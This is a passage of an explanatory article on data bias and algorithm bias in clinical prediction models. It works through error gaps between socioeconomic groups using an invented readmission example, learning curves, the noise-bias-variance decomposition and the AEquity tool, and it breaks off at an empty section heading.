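# Data bias and algorithm bias in clinical AI, and choosing fair training cohorts by social determinants of health

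## The two kinds of bias in clinical AI

Bias in clinical AI is a pattern in which a medical prediction model makes more mistakes, or more harmful ones, for some groups of patients than for others. The groups may differ by race, sex, age, income or neighbourhood. It has two broad sources. Data bias occurs when the records used to train the model leave out some patients or describe them badly. Algorithm bias occurs when developers' choices make the model serve one group worse than another, even if the records are sound. The two often occur together, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line between them.

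In 2025, about 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up, according to a national survey analysed in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026).

### How a clinical prediction model works

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate, usually as a probability, whether the patient has a condition now or will have some event later. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons et al., 2024), a guideline on how to report such models, describes their main use as supporting decisions about whether to order more tests, watch for deterioration, or start treatment. The Framingham score for heart disease is a familiar example. Some models are simple enough to calculate on paper, while others come from machine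 learning, in which a computer works out the rule from many past examples.

Developers start from a target population, the patients on whom doctors will use the model. They then assemble a training cohort, the patients whose records the model learns from. Each patient's records supply predictors (age, diagnoses, earlier visits) and a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, such as "readmitted" or "not readmitted". Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as they can. The training objective, a formula that the developers choose beforehand, defines how close a match is.

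The next step is to test the model on patients whose records were not used to train it. Collins and colleagues insist on this separation and also want the test patients to represent the population in which the model will be used. Once the model is in use, it gives each new patient a score, and staff act on scores above a threshold.

A dementia study at the Mayo Clinic shows the steps in order. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of residents of one Minnesota county, one of 3,041 people and the other of 19,572. They used five years of each person's diagnosis codes, plus age and sex, to predict whether dementia would appear in the following year. They set aside a random 30% of each group for testing. Within the other 70%, they compared different settings, each time holding back a fifth of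 the patients to check performance, and then retrained on the whole 70%. They then measured errors on the untouched 30%. They did this with four types of model on the same records.

### Data bias

Data bias is error that falls unequally on patient groups because of who is in the training records, what is missing from them, or how clinicians recorded the outcomes. The simplest form is a cohort with too few patients from some group. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, describe a melanoma detector that matched a board-certified dermatologist but had trained mostly on light skin. They expect it to do worse on dark skin, which is a reasonable inference from the make-up of the cohort but not a measured result.

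A group can also be well represented in a dataset but have incomplete records. People with housing problems, unstable work or no insurance often receive care at several places, and Wang and colleagues note that a hospital would have to combine several sources to see their full history, which is often impractical. Many models count past visits, tests and prescriptions, so a patient whose visits happened elsewhere looks like one who had none, and the model may score patients with better access to care as higher risk.

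Faulty measurement is a different problem, because the entry exists but is wrong. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical paper on the concept of algorithmic bias, recounts that blood-oxygen monitors calibrated for lighter skin often fail to detect clinically important oxygen levels in people with dark skin. The monitors are not AI, but their readings go into patient records, and the error passes into every model trained on those records. *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* describes this route for clinical measurements in general.

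Labels can also be faulty. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* (Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall, 2024) reports that women and ethnic minority patients are more likely to have a missed or late diagnosis of cardiovascular disease. A model trained on those diagnoses learns to classify some sick women as healthy. Testing can miss this error because the test records usually contain the same missed diagnoses.

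### Algorithm bias

Algorithm bias is unequal error that comes from the designers' choices of model type, training objective, training length and thresholds. Sometimes the choice is explicit in the formula. For example, a calculator that estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean included race correction factors that lowered the estimate for African American and Hispanic women. The fairness survey *AI-driven healthcare* reports that the factors had no robust scientific justification and discouraged these women from attempting such a birth.

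More often, the form of the model causes harm that goes unnoticed. A model may assume that a predictor means the same thing in everyone, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) uses the term "aggregation bias" for the error that results when this assumption is wrong. In a stroke model that Wang and colleagues discuss, colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were statistically significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but indicate that a person sees doctors often, so the model could perform poorly for people who rarely do.

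Most training objectives reward being right on average. Fahim, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine*, give the example of a set of medical images of which 80% are healthy and 20% diseased. A program that labels every image healthy is 80% accurate but clinically worthless. Similarly, a small group of patients adds little to the average, so a model can do well on the objective while doing poorly for that group.

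Bias can arise even when nothing is wrong with the data. Stinson reports a demonstration by Ghadiri and colleagues using k-means, a standard method that sorts points into clusters by placing cluster centres to minimise the total distance from points to centres. The artificial data contained one large, spread-out group and one small group some way off. When the researchers asked for two clusters, the method put both centres inside the large group, far from the small one. A modest change to this objective gave each group its own centre. No record was missing or mistaken, so the objective alone explains the original result.

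Thresholds come last in the sequence and are easy to overlook. By convention, patients who score above 10 on LACE, a widely used four-item score for the risk of returning to hospital, count as high risk. Wang and colleagues found mixed evidence for that cut-off, and it is unclear how a different one would affect different groups. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will return but also raises more false alarms. If one group tends to score lower than another, a single threshold will produce a different mix of errors in each. Developers also decide how long to train a model, and if they stop early, it may have learned the patterns of the larger group but not yet those of a smaller one.

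### Two senses of "algorithmic bias"

The literature's usual term, "algorithmic bias", does not mean the same as algorithm bias, or at least not reliably.

Health research mostly uses the broad sense of algorithmic bias. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias* (Panch, Mattie and Atun, 2019) defines it as the application of an algorithm that compounds existing inequities, for instance in race, income or disability, and so widens them in health systems. This definition covers an algorithm's effects, whatever their cause. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses the term for any difference between groups in a model's results or performance that may lead to unequal care or outcomes. In this sense, data bias is one cause of algorithmic bias.

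*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) uses "algorithm bias" in the narrow sense, for bias that comes from the model itself and can occur even when the data are unbiased. It notes that other writers use the term for the worsening of existing inequities. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, avoid the ambiguity by using the terms data-driven and design-driven bias. Other authors switch between the senses. Fahim and colleagues, for example, put data biases and algorithmic biases under separate headings but open the second section with algorithms trained on biased data sets.

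The sentence "algorithmic bias comes from unrepresentative data" is often true in the broad sense of "algorithmic bias" and close to a contradiction in the narrow one, so two people can argue over it at length without disagreeing about any fact. Stinson thinks the word "algorithm" causes similar confusion. The claim that algorithms can be biased sounds silly if the word means a piece of mathematics, and obvious if it means a whole decision system at work in a hospital or a police force. Stinson uses a definition in between, a set of rules for a particular task, and argues that such rules can be biased.

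### Why the border is disputed

Even when the terms are clearly defined, some faults are hard to classify as either data bias or algorithm bias, because assembling training data involves design decisions. Someone decides which patients to include, which variables to keep and which recorded outcome to use as the label.

Labelling faults are the hardest to classify as data bias or algorithm bias. Wang and colleagues' 2022 checklist puts a badly chosen label under "model definition and design", a stage before data collection, while Mihan and colleagues discuss labelling faults together with other faults of the training data. Papers disagree even about one well-known programme that used patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. *Toward equitable digital health* treats this as a poor selection of variables, while *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based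 simulation* treats it as a fault of the training data. Both readings are defensible. The cost figures may have been accurate, and the mistake was treating them as a measure of need.

Exclusions raise the same difficulty. In the dementia study, Liu and colleagues left out everyone with no record in the five-year window, and everyone without dementia who lacked a further year of follow-up. Both rules make sense, since a model cannot learn from an empty history or an unobserved outcome, but they probably exclude a disproportionate number of people who rarely reach a clinic. The resulting gap is in the data, but it was created by rules the researchers wrote.

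Some authors conclude that the emphasis on data has gone too far. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it a common misconception that bias originates in the data, and warns that a fixation on data leads people to expect that they can solve a wide problem by "removing" bias from a file. *Bias by Design* (2025), which draws on hospital projects covering conditions from Parkinson's disease to hearing loss, takes a compatible view but focuses on how data is collected. It argues that the data collection plan is the neglected design decision, and that success often depends more on this plan than on the model's architecture.

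Stinson offers the most useful approach, which is to ask separately where a fault lies and who is responsible for it. A badly chosen label is a fault in the training data, because a developer could change the model type, the objective and the threshold, and the new model would still learn to predict the wrong thing. It is therefore sensible to class it as data bias, even though the designers who picked the label are responsible for it. Classifying the fault this way helps a hospital find what to repair, but it does not excuse anyone.

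### Social determinants of health

Race and sex have received much of the attention in this field, but many of the mechanisms above involve income, housing and access to care. These are social determinants of health, the non-medical conditions that affect health, which also include education and food. Researchers most often use socioeconomic status (SES), a person's economic and social position, which Liu and colleagues describe as a core component of social determinants.

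SES can distort a model. Wang and colleagues point out in the checklist study that patients with low SES are more likely to visit an emergency department for routine care, so the same visit may indicate a different state of health in a poor patient than in a rich one. Leaving social conditions out can also make a model less accurate. Mihan and colleagues warn that heart-risk equations with only biological inputs may underestimate the risk in deprived populations.

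### Measuring the error gap

To say that a model serves low-SES patients worse, one has to count its mistakes, and a yes-or-no prediction can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a patient who goes on to have the outcome (a false negative), or flag a patient who does not (a false positive, or false alarm). The formulas, as Liu and colleagues give them in substance, are these:

- False negative rate = missed patients ÷ all patients who had the outcome
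- False positive rate = false alarms ÷ all patients who did not have the outcome
- Balanced error rate = (false negative rate + false positive rate) ÷ 2

The error gap is the difference in an error rate between two groups of patients.

Suppose a hospital network builds a model to predict unplanned readmission, a patient's unexpected return to hospital soon after discharge. Wang and colleagues note in their 2024 study that the US federal agency that runs Medicare has penalised hospitals with excessive readmission rates since 2012, and that hospitals use risk scores to decide who gets extra help with discharge and the weeks after it. The network tests its model on 1,600 patients outside the training cohort.

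| | Low-SES patients | Higher-SES patients |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients | 400 | 1,200 |
| Readmitted | 100 | 200 |
| Readmitted but missed | 40 | 50 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 25% |
| Not readmitted | 300 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 60 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% |
| Balanced error rate | 30% | 20% |

The balanced error rate is 10 percentage points higher for low-SES patients than for higher-SES patients. Most of this gap comes from missed readmissions. The model fails to flag 40% of the low-SES patients who will be readmitted, compared with 25% of the higher-SES patients.

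The overall error rate doesn't show this difference. The model is wrong for 300 of the 1,600 patients, or just under 19%. That is much closer to the rate for higher-SES patients (17%) than to the rate for low-SES patients (25%) because there are three times as many higher-SES patients. Accuracy is also misleading because only 300 of the 1,600 patients return. A model that flagged nobody would be right 81% of the time, as accurate as the network's model, but its balanced error rate would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

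Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. With only 100 readmitted low-SES patients in the test set, the usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 4 to 16 points for the true gap. Liu and colleagues handled this uncertainty by drawing 1,000 random resamples of their test patients and recalculating the balanced error rate in each.

Real readmission models do not always show the same pattern as the invented one. Wang and colleagues (2024) evaluated several on 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. In Maryland, LACE missed 65% of the readmitted patients from low-income areas and 71% of the others. Among patients who were not readmitted, it raised false alarms for 15% of those from low-income areas and 11% of the others. Because these gaps run in opposite directions, they nearly cancel out in the balanced error rate, the average of the two rates, which was 40% for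 the low-income group and 41% for the others. The share of wrong predictions was still higher in the low-income group (21% against 17%), which is a good reason to report both rates next to their average.

The researchers also questioned whether the false alarms were really false. Their low-income patients had more chronic illness and longer stays, and some who did not return may have needed care but delayed it or went without. If so, the model was right about their health and the labels were wrong.

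The invented network's 10-point gap could likewise have come from too few low-SES patients in the training cohort, visits missing from their records, an objective that favoured the larger group, or a badly placed threshold. The table would look the same in each case, so separating the causes requires further tests.

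## How to tell whether an error gap comes from the data or the model

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proposed tracing an error gap to its causes by splitting each group's error into noise, bias and variance and comparing these parts between groups. Each part has a different remedy, so a hospital that knows which parts differ knows what kind of fix to try.

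### Noise, bias and variance

If the network assembled a thousand training cohorts of the same size from the same population and trained the same type of model on each, the models' predictions would agree for most patients and differ for some.

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the recorded variables. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain record return to hospital. If every mistake counts the same, the best prediction for them is "not readmitted", which is wrong 30% of the time. A better model wouldn't help, because the patients who return have the same records as those who don't. Chen and colleagues attribute noise to unrecorded facts. For readmission, one such fact might be whether the patient has anyone at home to help. Reducing noise therefore requires collecting new variables.

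Variance is the error that comes from which patients happened to be in the training cohort. It is large when the predictions of the thousand models often differ from their majority prediction. Small cohorts cause it, especially with very flexible models, which can fit the quirks of a few patients. The usual remedy is to train on more patients.

In this scheme, bias is the error that arises when a model's form doesn't fit the true pattern. The majority prediction of the thousand models then differs from the best possible prediction. For example, if risk rises with age, levels off and then falls, a model that can only fit straight lines will get some ages wrong however many patients it learns from. Correcting this requires a more flexible model.

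This is a narrow statistical meaning of "bias". How much of this bias a model has does not determine whether it serves rich and poor patients equally well. The term "model bias" distinguishes it from data bias and algorithm bias.

In simplified form, the result that Chen and colleagues prove is:

- Error of a group = noise + model bias + variance
- Error gap = difference in noise + difference in model bias + difference in variance

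The decomposition holds for false negative rates, false positive rates, overall error rates and the squared errors of numerical predictions. It also holds for the balanced error rate, because that is the average of the first two. The three differences can have opposite signs, so a gap near zero may contain two large differences that cancel.

For yes-or-no predictions, the error rate is a weighted sum of noise, model bias and variance, because a model can be right by luck. Suppose that, for patients with a 30% chance of readmission, 80% of the models predict "not readmitted" and 20% predict the opposite. Noise is 30%, model bias is zero and variance is 20%. The error rate is 80% × 30% + 20% × 70%, or 38%, rather than the 50% that simple addition would give. The full formula multiplies the noise by 0.6 in this case, which gives 18% + 20%.

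Differences in noise and variance usually point to data bias, and a difference in model bias points to algorithm bias. The match is loose because a very flexible model also raises variance. Chen and colleagues also leave faulty labels out of their analysis. If some low-SES patients return to a different hospital and the network has no record of it, the decomposition counts "not readmitted" as the true outcome.

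### A gap that no model can close

It follows that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets new information or makes extra errors (Proposition 1 in Chen and colleagues). The best possible model has no model bias and no variance, so its gap is exactly the difference in noise. Any model with a smaller gap using the same information must make extra errors that offset some of that difference.

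Suppose noise alone would produce a 22% error rate for low-SES patients and 17% for higher-SES patients. Without new variables, the network can equalise these rates only by making more mistakes about the higher-SES patients. Some fairness methods do this by replacing some of a model's predictions with random ones. Chen and colleagues reasonably consider that unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

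*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) also supports this point. Even when every prediction is the best possible one for the patient's group, performance can differ between groups because their patients' risks are spread differently. It is easier to tell which patients will have the outcome in a group where nearly everyone has either a 2% or a 95% risk than in a group where many patients have a risk near 50%.

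Proposition 1 is sometimes a reason to accept an error gap, but only after a hospital has looked for more variables and come close to the best model. Chen and colleagues require both steps before any accuracy is traded for fairness.

### The learning-curve test

Variance is fairly easy to estimate directly, by retraining a model on resampled cohorts and counting how often its predictions change. Noise is much harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues tried three standard methods on census data, using a model to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. One method put the noise for men at no more than 4%, while another put it at no less than 10%.

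They therefore relied mainly on learning curves, which plot a model's error against the number of training patients. Across many types of model, such curves tend to follow an inverse power law:

error(n) = a × n^(−b) + d

Here n is the number of training patients from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows, and b sets how fast. With b = 0.5, for example, quadrupling n halves the first term. The floor, d, is the error that would remain with unlimited patients of the same kind.

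To draw the learning curves, a developer sets aside test patients, trains the model on random subsets of the remaining patients in increasing sizes, and records each group's test error at every size. The developer repeats this many times to average out the variation between random subsets, then fits a curve to each group's errors. If the curves are converging, more patients will narrow the gap. If they run parallel, more patients will lower both error rates but leave the gap unchanged.

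Chen and colleagues applied the test to 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital, 13.8% of whom died there. They used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted predictors, to predict these deaths using the words in clinical notes from the first 48 hours. The model's AUROC was 0.81, meaning it gave a random patient who died a higher predicted risk than a random survivor 81% of the time.

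The model's error rates differed between the five self-reported ethnic groups, but neither group size nor death rate determined which groups had more errors. Error rates were lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3% of the cohort, and highest for patients recorded as "Other". Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates, although their death rates were nearly the same (10.3% and 10.9%).

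The researchers then trained on subsets of increasing size, with 50 repeats. Error fell in every group, the power law fitted well, and some of the differences between groups narrowed. More patients would therefore help, but not in every subgroup. When the researchers sorted the notes into 50 topics, error among patients with cancer-related notes ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for the "Other" group. A larger cohort did not reliably reduce error for these patients, and the researchers recommended collecting more variables, such as laboratory results and a fuller history. The exact figures are uncertain, since the whole dataset had only 832 Hispanic patients and far fewer with cancer.

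The results on the income data were also mixed. The gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the fitted curves implied that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

### The network's curves

The invented network trained its readmission model on 10,000 patients, 1,200 of them low-SES and 8,800 higher-SES. It draws a learning curve for each group. Both curves have a = 2.6 and b = 0.5, but the floor d is 0.225 for low-SES patients and 0.172 for higher-SES patients.

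For low-SES patients, the first term is 2.6 ÷ √1,200, or 7.5%, and adding the floor of 22.5% gives the 30% error rate that the network measured. For higher-SES patients, the first term is 2.8% and the floor is 17.2%, which gives 20%. Of the 10-point gap, 4.7 points depend on cohort size and 5.3 points come from the difference between the floors.

| Training patients | Low-SES error | Higher-SES error | Gap |
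|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 low-SES, 8,800 higher-SES | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| 4,800 low-SES, 8,800 higher-SES | 26.3% | 20.0% | 6.3 points |
| 8,800 low-SES, 8,800 higher-SES | 25.3% | 20.0% | 5.3 points |
| Unlimited numbers of both | 22.5% | 17.2% | 5.3 points |

Quadrupling the number of low-SES patients cuts the gap from 10 points to about 6. Making the two groups the same size cuts it to about 5, and it stays there however many patients the network then adds to both groups.

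The network could narrow the gap further by adding only low-SES patients, but even an unlimited number would leave 2.5 points (22.5% against 20.0%). That figure would also understate the problem, because it compares low-SES patients at their error floor with higher-SES patients still above theirs. The gap would widen again as soon as the network added higher-SES patients. Even reaching 3 points this way would take more than 250,000 low-SES patients, so in practice the network has to address the floors. It would still need to compare the cost of new data with that of a new model.

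### Where the curves can mislead

A fitted curve is a forecast, and its floor is the least certain part. Using artificial data with known noise, Chen and colleagues showed that curves fitted to small samples often missed the true noise level, because the first term dominates at ordinary cohort sizes. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that extrapolations from pilot data vary in accuracy.

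Some curves don't have the assumed shape. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) computed learning curves for many model types on 265 datasets and found that about 14% departed significantly from that shape, for example because error rose for a while as data were added. The share was 5.3% for logistic regression and 3.0% for random forests, which average many decision trees, but 27.9% for a basic neural network. The test is therefore safer for the simple models common in hospitals.

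Another problem is that the formula counts only patients from the group itself, although a model trained on everyone also learns about low-SES patients from higher-SES ones. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for the total number of training patients:

error = σ² × (patients in the group)^(−p) + τ² × (all patients)^(−q) + δ

In this version, δ is the error floor, and τ measures how much the group gains from everyone's data. If the network shrinks the whole cohort, the group's size and the total size change together, so it can't separate their effects. A better design keeps the 8,800 higher-SES patients fixed and varies only the number of low-SES patients. Chen and colleagues did the equivalent with book reviews, holding the number for male authors at 1,939 and varying the number for female authors. The error for female authors fell sharply as their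 reviews were added.

All of these forecasts assume that the new patients resemble the old ones. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested what happens when the new patients come from a different hospital. Using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals, they trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. This sometimes raised the model's accuracy for a group and sometimes lowered it. Neither the group's share of the enlarged cohort nor the number of its patients added reliably predicted the change.

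Chance probably explains part of this, since each test used 400 patients, very few of them from the smaller ethnic groups. At one hospital, every outside source lowered accuracy for the "Other" group, which would have had about 20 patients in the test. Still, the network shouldn't assume that 3,600 low-SES patients from another city will produce the results in the second row of its table.

### Splitting the floor

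A floor contains both noise and model bias. Reducing the network's 5.3 points would take new variables if they are noise, or a different model if they are model bias.

Chen and colleagues point out that noise depends on the patients and the recorded variables, not on the model. When two models learn from the same records, a difference between their gaps must therefore come from model bias or variance. If the network's model is a logistic regression, the network can train a more flexible type, such as gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, and draw the curves again.

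If the new model lowered the low-SES floor from 22.5% to 20% and the other floor stayed at 17.2%, then 2.5 points of the gap would have come from bias in the old model. The remaining 2.8 points could be noise or model bias that both types share. If neither floor moved, noise would become the more likely explanation, and each further model type that stopped at the same level would make noise more likely still. Even then, the comparison could not prove that no model bias remained.

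For yes-or-no predictions, noise cancels only approximately, because its weight depends on how often the model makes the best prediction. Small test sets are a bigger problem, since the network's 10-point gap is uncertain by several points either way. The network should test both models on the same patients and resample those patients to see whether the difference between the gaps persists.

Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, tried to estimate the lowest achievable error directly. They trained a model to predict the probability of the outcome on a sample in which half the patients had it, then measured how far its probabilities were from 50% for patients outside the training data. If every probability is 50%, the variables carry no usable information about the outcome. The further the probabilities are from 50%, the lower the achievable error.

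One of their datasets concerned hospital readmission, with 99,343 hospital stays of people with diabetes:

| Model type | Balanced error rate | Estimated lowest achievable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Logistic regression | 39.8% | 39.5% |
| Random forest | 46.5% | 37.9% |
| Basic neural network | 48.5% | 43.3% |

The random forest performed close to chance, but gradient boosting did much better on the same records, so the random forest's shortfall came from the model. Even so, any model could reach only modest accuracy on these records. Adding clinical variables to purely administrative ones lowered the estimated minimum error from 42.5% to 37.9%, a reduction that changing the model could not achieve.

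The perfect match in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because any model whose probabilities agree with observed frequencies will have an error rate close to its own estimated minimum, even if it misses useful patterns. The evidence is stronger when several types of model arrive at the same minimum. In the other two datasets, both on diabetes, the four estimated minimums were within 1 and 2 points of each other, respectively, while the models' actual error rates were spread over 17 and 18 points. Chowdhury and colleagues did not break the results down by patient group, but a hospital could run the procedure on each group separately and compare the minimums.

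### How AEquity works

Learning curves need a large set of labelled records and do not check the labels. AEquity, a tool developed mainly at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, needs a small sample and includes a check on the label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant et al., 2025) describes the current version.

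It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. The loss is the difference between the original and rebuilt records. As the autoencoder trains on more records, the loss drops quickly at first and then slowly. An earlier paper, *Autoencoders for sample size estimation for fully connected neural network classifiers* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), found that the bend where the drop slows roughly marks the sample size at which an ordinary classifier starts to learn anything useful. Adding data barely changed the classifier's performance until the sample size passed the bend, after which performance rose as the loss fell.

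The procedure for comparing two groups runs as follows:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group. The researchers used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.
2. For one outcome, such as a collapsed lung, train the autoencoder on growing numbers of records from the first group and find the bend in its loss curve. The AEquity value is the base-2 logarithm of the sample size at the bend, so a value of 10 means 1,024 records. A higher value means that the group is harder to learn.
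3. Do the same for the second group, and then for both groups pooled.
4. If there are several candidate labels, choose the one for which the two groups' values are closest.
5. If the pooled value is lower than both groups' values, collect equal numbers from each group. The groups resemble each other enough for the records of one to help with the other, and the fault is too few patients from one of them, which the researchers call sampling bias.
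6. If the pooled value is higher than either group's value, collect from one group alone. The researchers call this complexity bias and attribute it to a group in which the condition shows up in more varied ways.

For X-rays, an existing image model first turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the autoencoder works on those. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *An AI-Guided Data Centric Strategy to Detect and Mitigate Biases in Healthcare*, an earlier account of the tool, give the values for two findings:

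| | Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Edema (fluid in the lungs) |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 10.10 (about 1,100 images) | 8.78 (about 440) |
| White patients | 9.50 (about 720) | 9.12 (about 560) |
| Pooled | 9.44 (about 690) | 9.48 (about 710) |
| What the researchers collected | Equal numbers | Black patients only |

The pneumothorax decision follows from the rules, but the edema decision doesn't, at least as the 2025 paper prints them. When the pooled value is high, the printed procedure favours the group with the higher value, so a hospital following it for edema would have collected images from White patients. The researchers collected images from Black patients instead, in line with their statement elsewhere that the disadvantaged group should have priority.

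### What AEquity achieved

On chest X-rays, the researchers chose 30,000 training images according to the AEquity values and compared the result with a training set of the same size collected without them. They measured the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients for nine findings, and it shrank for all nine. For the seven with a clear disadvantage to Black patients, the reductions ranged from 29% to 96.5%. These are five of them:

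| Finding | White patients, before and after | Black patients, before and after | Reported cut in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Edema | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.79 | 60.0% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Consolidation (fluid-filled lung tissue) | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.61 | 29.0% |

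For atelectasis and edema, the model improved greatly for Black patients and got no worse for White patients. For pneumonia, the model did not improve for Black patients, and the gap narrowed only because it got worse for White patients. For consolidation, the model got worse for both groups.

The benefit also depended on the model. The results above come from ResNet-50, an established type of image model. With a much larger vision transformer, the change of data narrowed the pneumothorax gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Changing the model helped Black patients more than changing the data did, raising their AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.68 to 0.74 on the ordinary training set, but it helped White patients even more.

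The Medicaid results are the most directly related to social circumstances, because Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In the 2023 account, the AEquity value for X-rays labelled "no finding" was 10.8 for Black patients on Medicaid and 9.2 for Black patients with private insurance. These values correspond to a threefold difference in the estimated number of images needed.

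After the researchers adjusted the training data, the model's false negative rate for Black Medicaid patients (the share of those with a finding whom it wrongly labeled "no finding") fell by about 10 percentage points. The 2025 paper reports that the gap between this group and White patients shrank by 33.3% for false negative rates and by 14.4% for true positive rates. These figures can't both be right as simple gaps, because the two rates add up to 100%, so the gap between groups must be the same size in each. The direction of the change is credible, but the exact percentages may not be reliable.

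The researchers used claims data to test the choice of label in the well-known programme that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Among patients whom a model would rank as high-risk, the AEquity values of Black and White patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost and by 0.41 when it was avoidable costs. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was only 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the rules select that label.

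A learning curve would have missed this fault because the models predicted costs about equally well for both races. The test was easy, however, because the researchers already knew which label was better. Even with the better label, a difference of 0.34 remained among low-risk patients.

They also tried the tool where nobody had reported a bias before, using a US national health survey of 47,261 people to predict death. The groups' values were closest for death within five years, so they chose that label, gave priority to data from Black participants and reported that the AUROC gap fell by up to 80%. The comparison model predicted death within one year from ordinary data, so part of the improvement may come from predicting a different outcome, with many more deaths to learn from.

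### The limits of AEquity

AEquity values are useful only for comparing groups on the same outcome. The 2022 work showed that the underlying estimate gets worse as more labels are wrong. This could affect the X-ray results, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and for most findings the researchers could not rule out that mislabelling rates differed by race.

If the check exposes a faulty label, finding a better one still takes clinical experts and may be expensive. The tool also does not explain why a group is harder to learn. It would give the same high value for patients who reach hospital late, with more advanced disease, as for patients whose disease naturally varies more.

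The main drawback for the invented network is that every AEquity rule leads to a change in the data. No rule covers the case where the data are adequate and the model is at fault, and none leads to recording a new variable. Running AEquity on the readmission records might show whether the network should recruit equal numbers of patients or only low-SES patients, and whether readmission is a sound label. The network would still have to train a second model to find out how much of the 5.3 points is model bias.

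## Is data bias easier to fix?

Adding enough low-SES patients to the training cohort would close nearly half of the network's 10-point gap. This part of the gap is widely considered easier to fix because it comes from the data.

The best-known advocate of working on the data first is Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who promotes "data-centric AI", which means improving the training data while leaving the model's code mostly alone. In the letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, Ng writes that for many practical applications "it's more effective instead to focus on improving the Data". That letter is about how well AI systems work in general, but in the IEEE Spectrum interview *Andrew Ng*, Ng also presents the approach as a way to address bias. MIT CSAIL's course page *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI* comes closest to calling these methods easier, referring to their "power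 (and often simplicity)".

Medical writers make similar claims. In *We must tackle bias in AI (with a data-centric approach)*, Hansen, whose company sells data tools, favors working on the data over using fairness algorithms. *How can artificial intelligence decrease cognitive and work burden*, a clinical article, states that AI bias is "usually derived from statistical bias in existing data", which would make the data the natural place to start. These are opinions, and nobody seems to have measured whether data bias is easier to fix than algorithm bias.

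"Easier" can mean at least four things. Data bias could be easier to detect, cheaper to repair, repairable with less loss of accuracy, or open to longer-lasting repairs. There are reasonable arguments for most of these claims. A developer can count the low-SES patients in a cohort before training anything, but a design fault shows up only in a trained model. Adding patients need not make the model worse for anyone, while a rule that forces equal error rates may do so by adding errors. A better cohort can also serve the network's later models, whereas developers have to build a fairness constraint into each new model. The argument that data bias is cheaper to repair is weaker, and the best-known critic of the data-first view disputes it directly.

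### Hooker's argument

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, disputes the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Hooker criticizes data repairs such as resampling, which draws a small group's records more often, and reweighting, which counts errors on that group more heavily. These repairs require the developer to know in advance which attributes cause the bias, and the dataset to record those attributes completely, along with every variable that can stand in for them.

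Hooker thinks real datasets rarely meet both conditions. Race and gender categories differ between datasets, and many people find the questions intrusive, so the answers are incomplete or unreliable. Deleting a sensitive attribute doesn't help much, since a model can often reconstruct it from other variables. If clean data can't be guaranteed, the remaining harm depends partly on how the model handles flaws in the data. Hooker therefore recommends working on model design, which is "often more feasible than collecting comprehensive labels". Hooker also worries that calling bias a data problem lets model designers treat it as someone else's responsibility.

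The argument against data repair being simple is strong, but it is weaker as a comparison with model repair, because many model repairs need the same group labels. For example, a method that gives more weight to the group with the worst error needs a group label for every training patient. Changing the training length or model size does not require those labels, but the developer still needs group labels for the test patients to check whether the change helped. In the invented network, the developer would have to record SES for 1,600 test patients instead of 10,000 training patients.

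### How design choices hurt small groups

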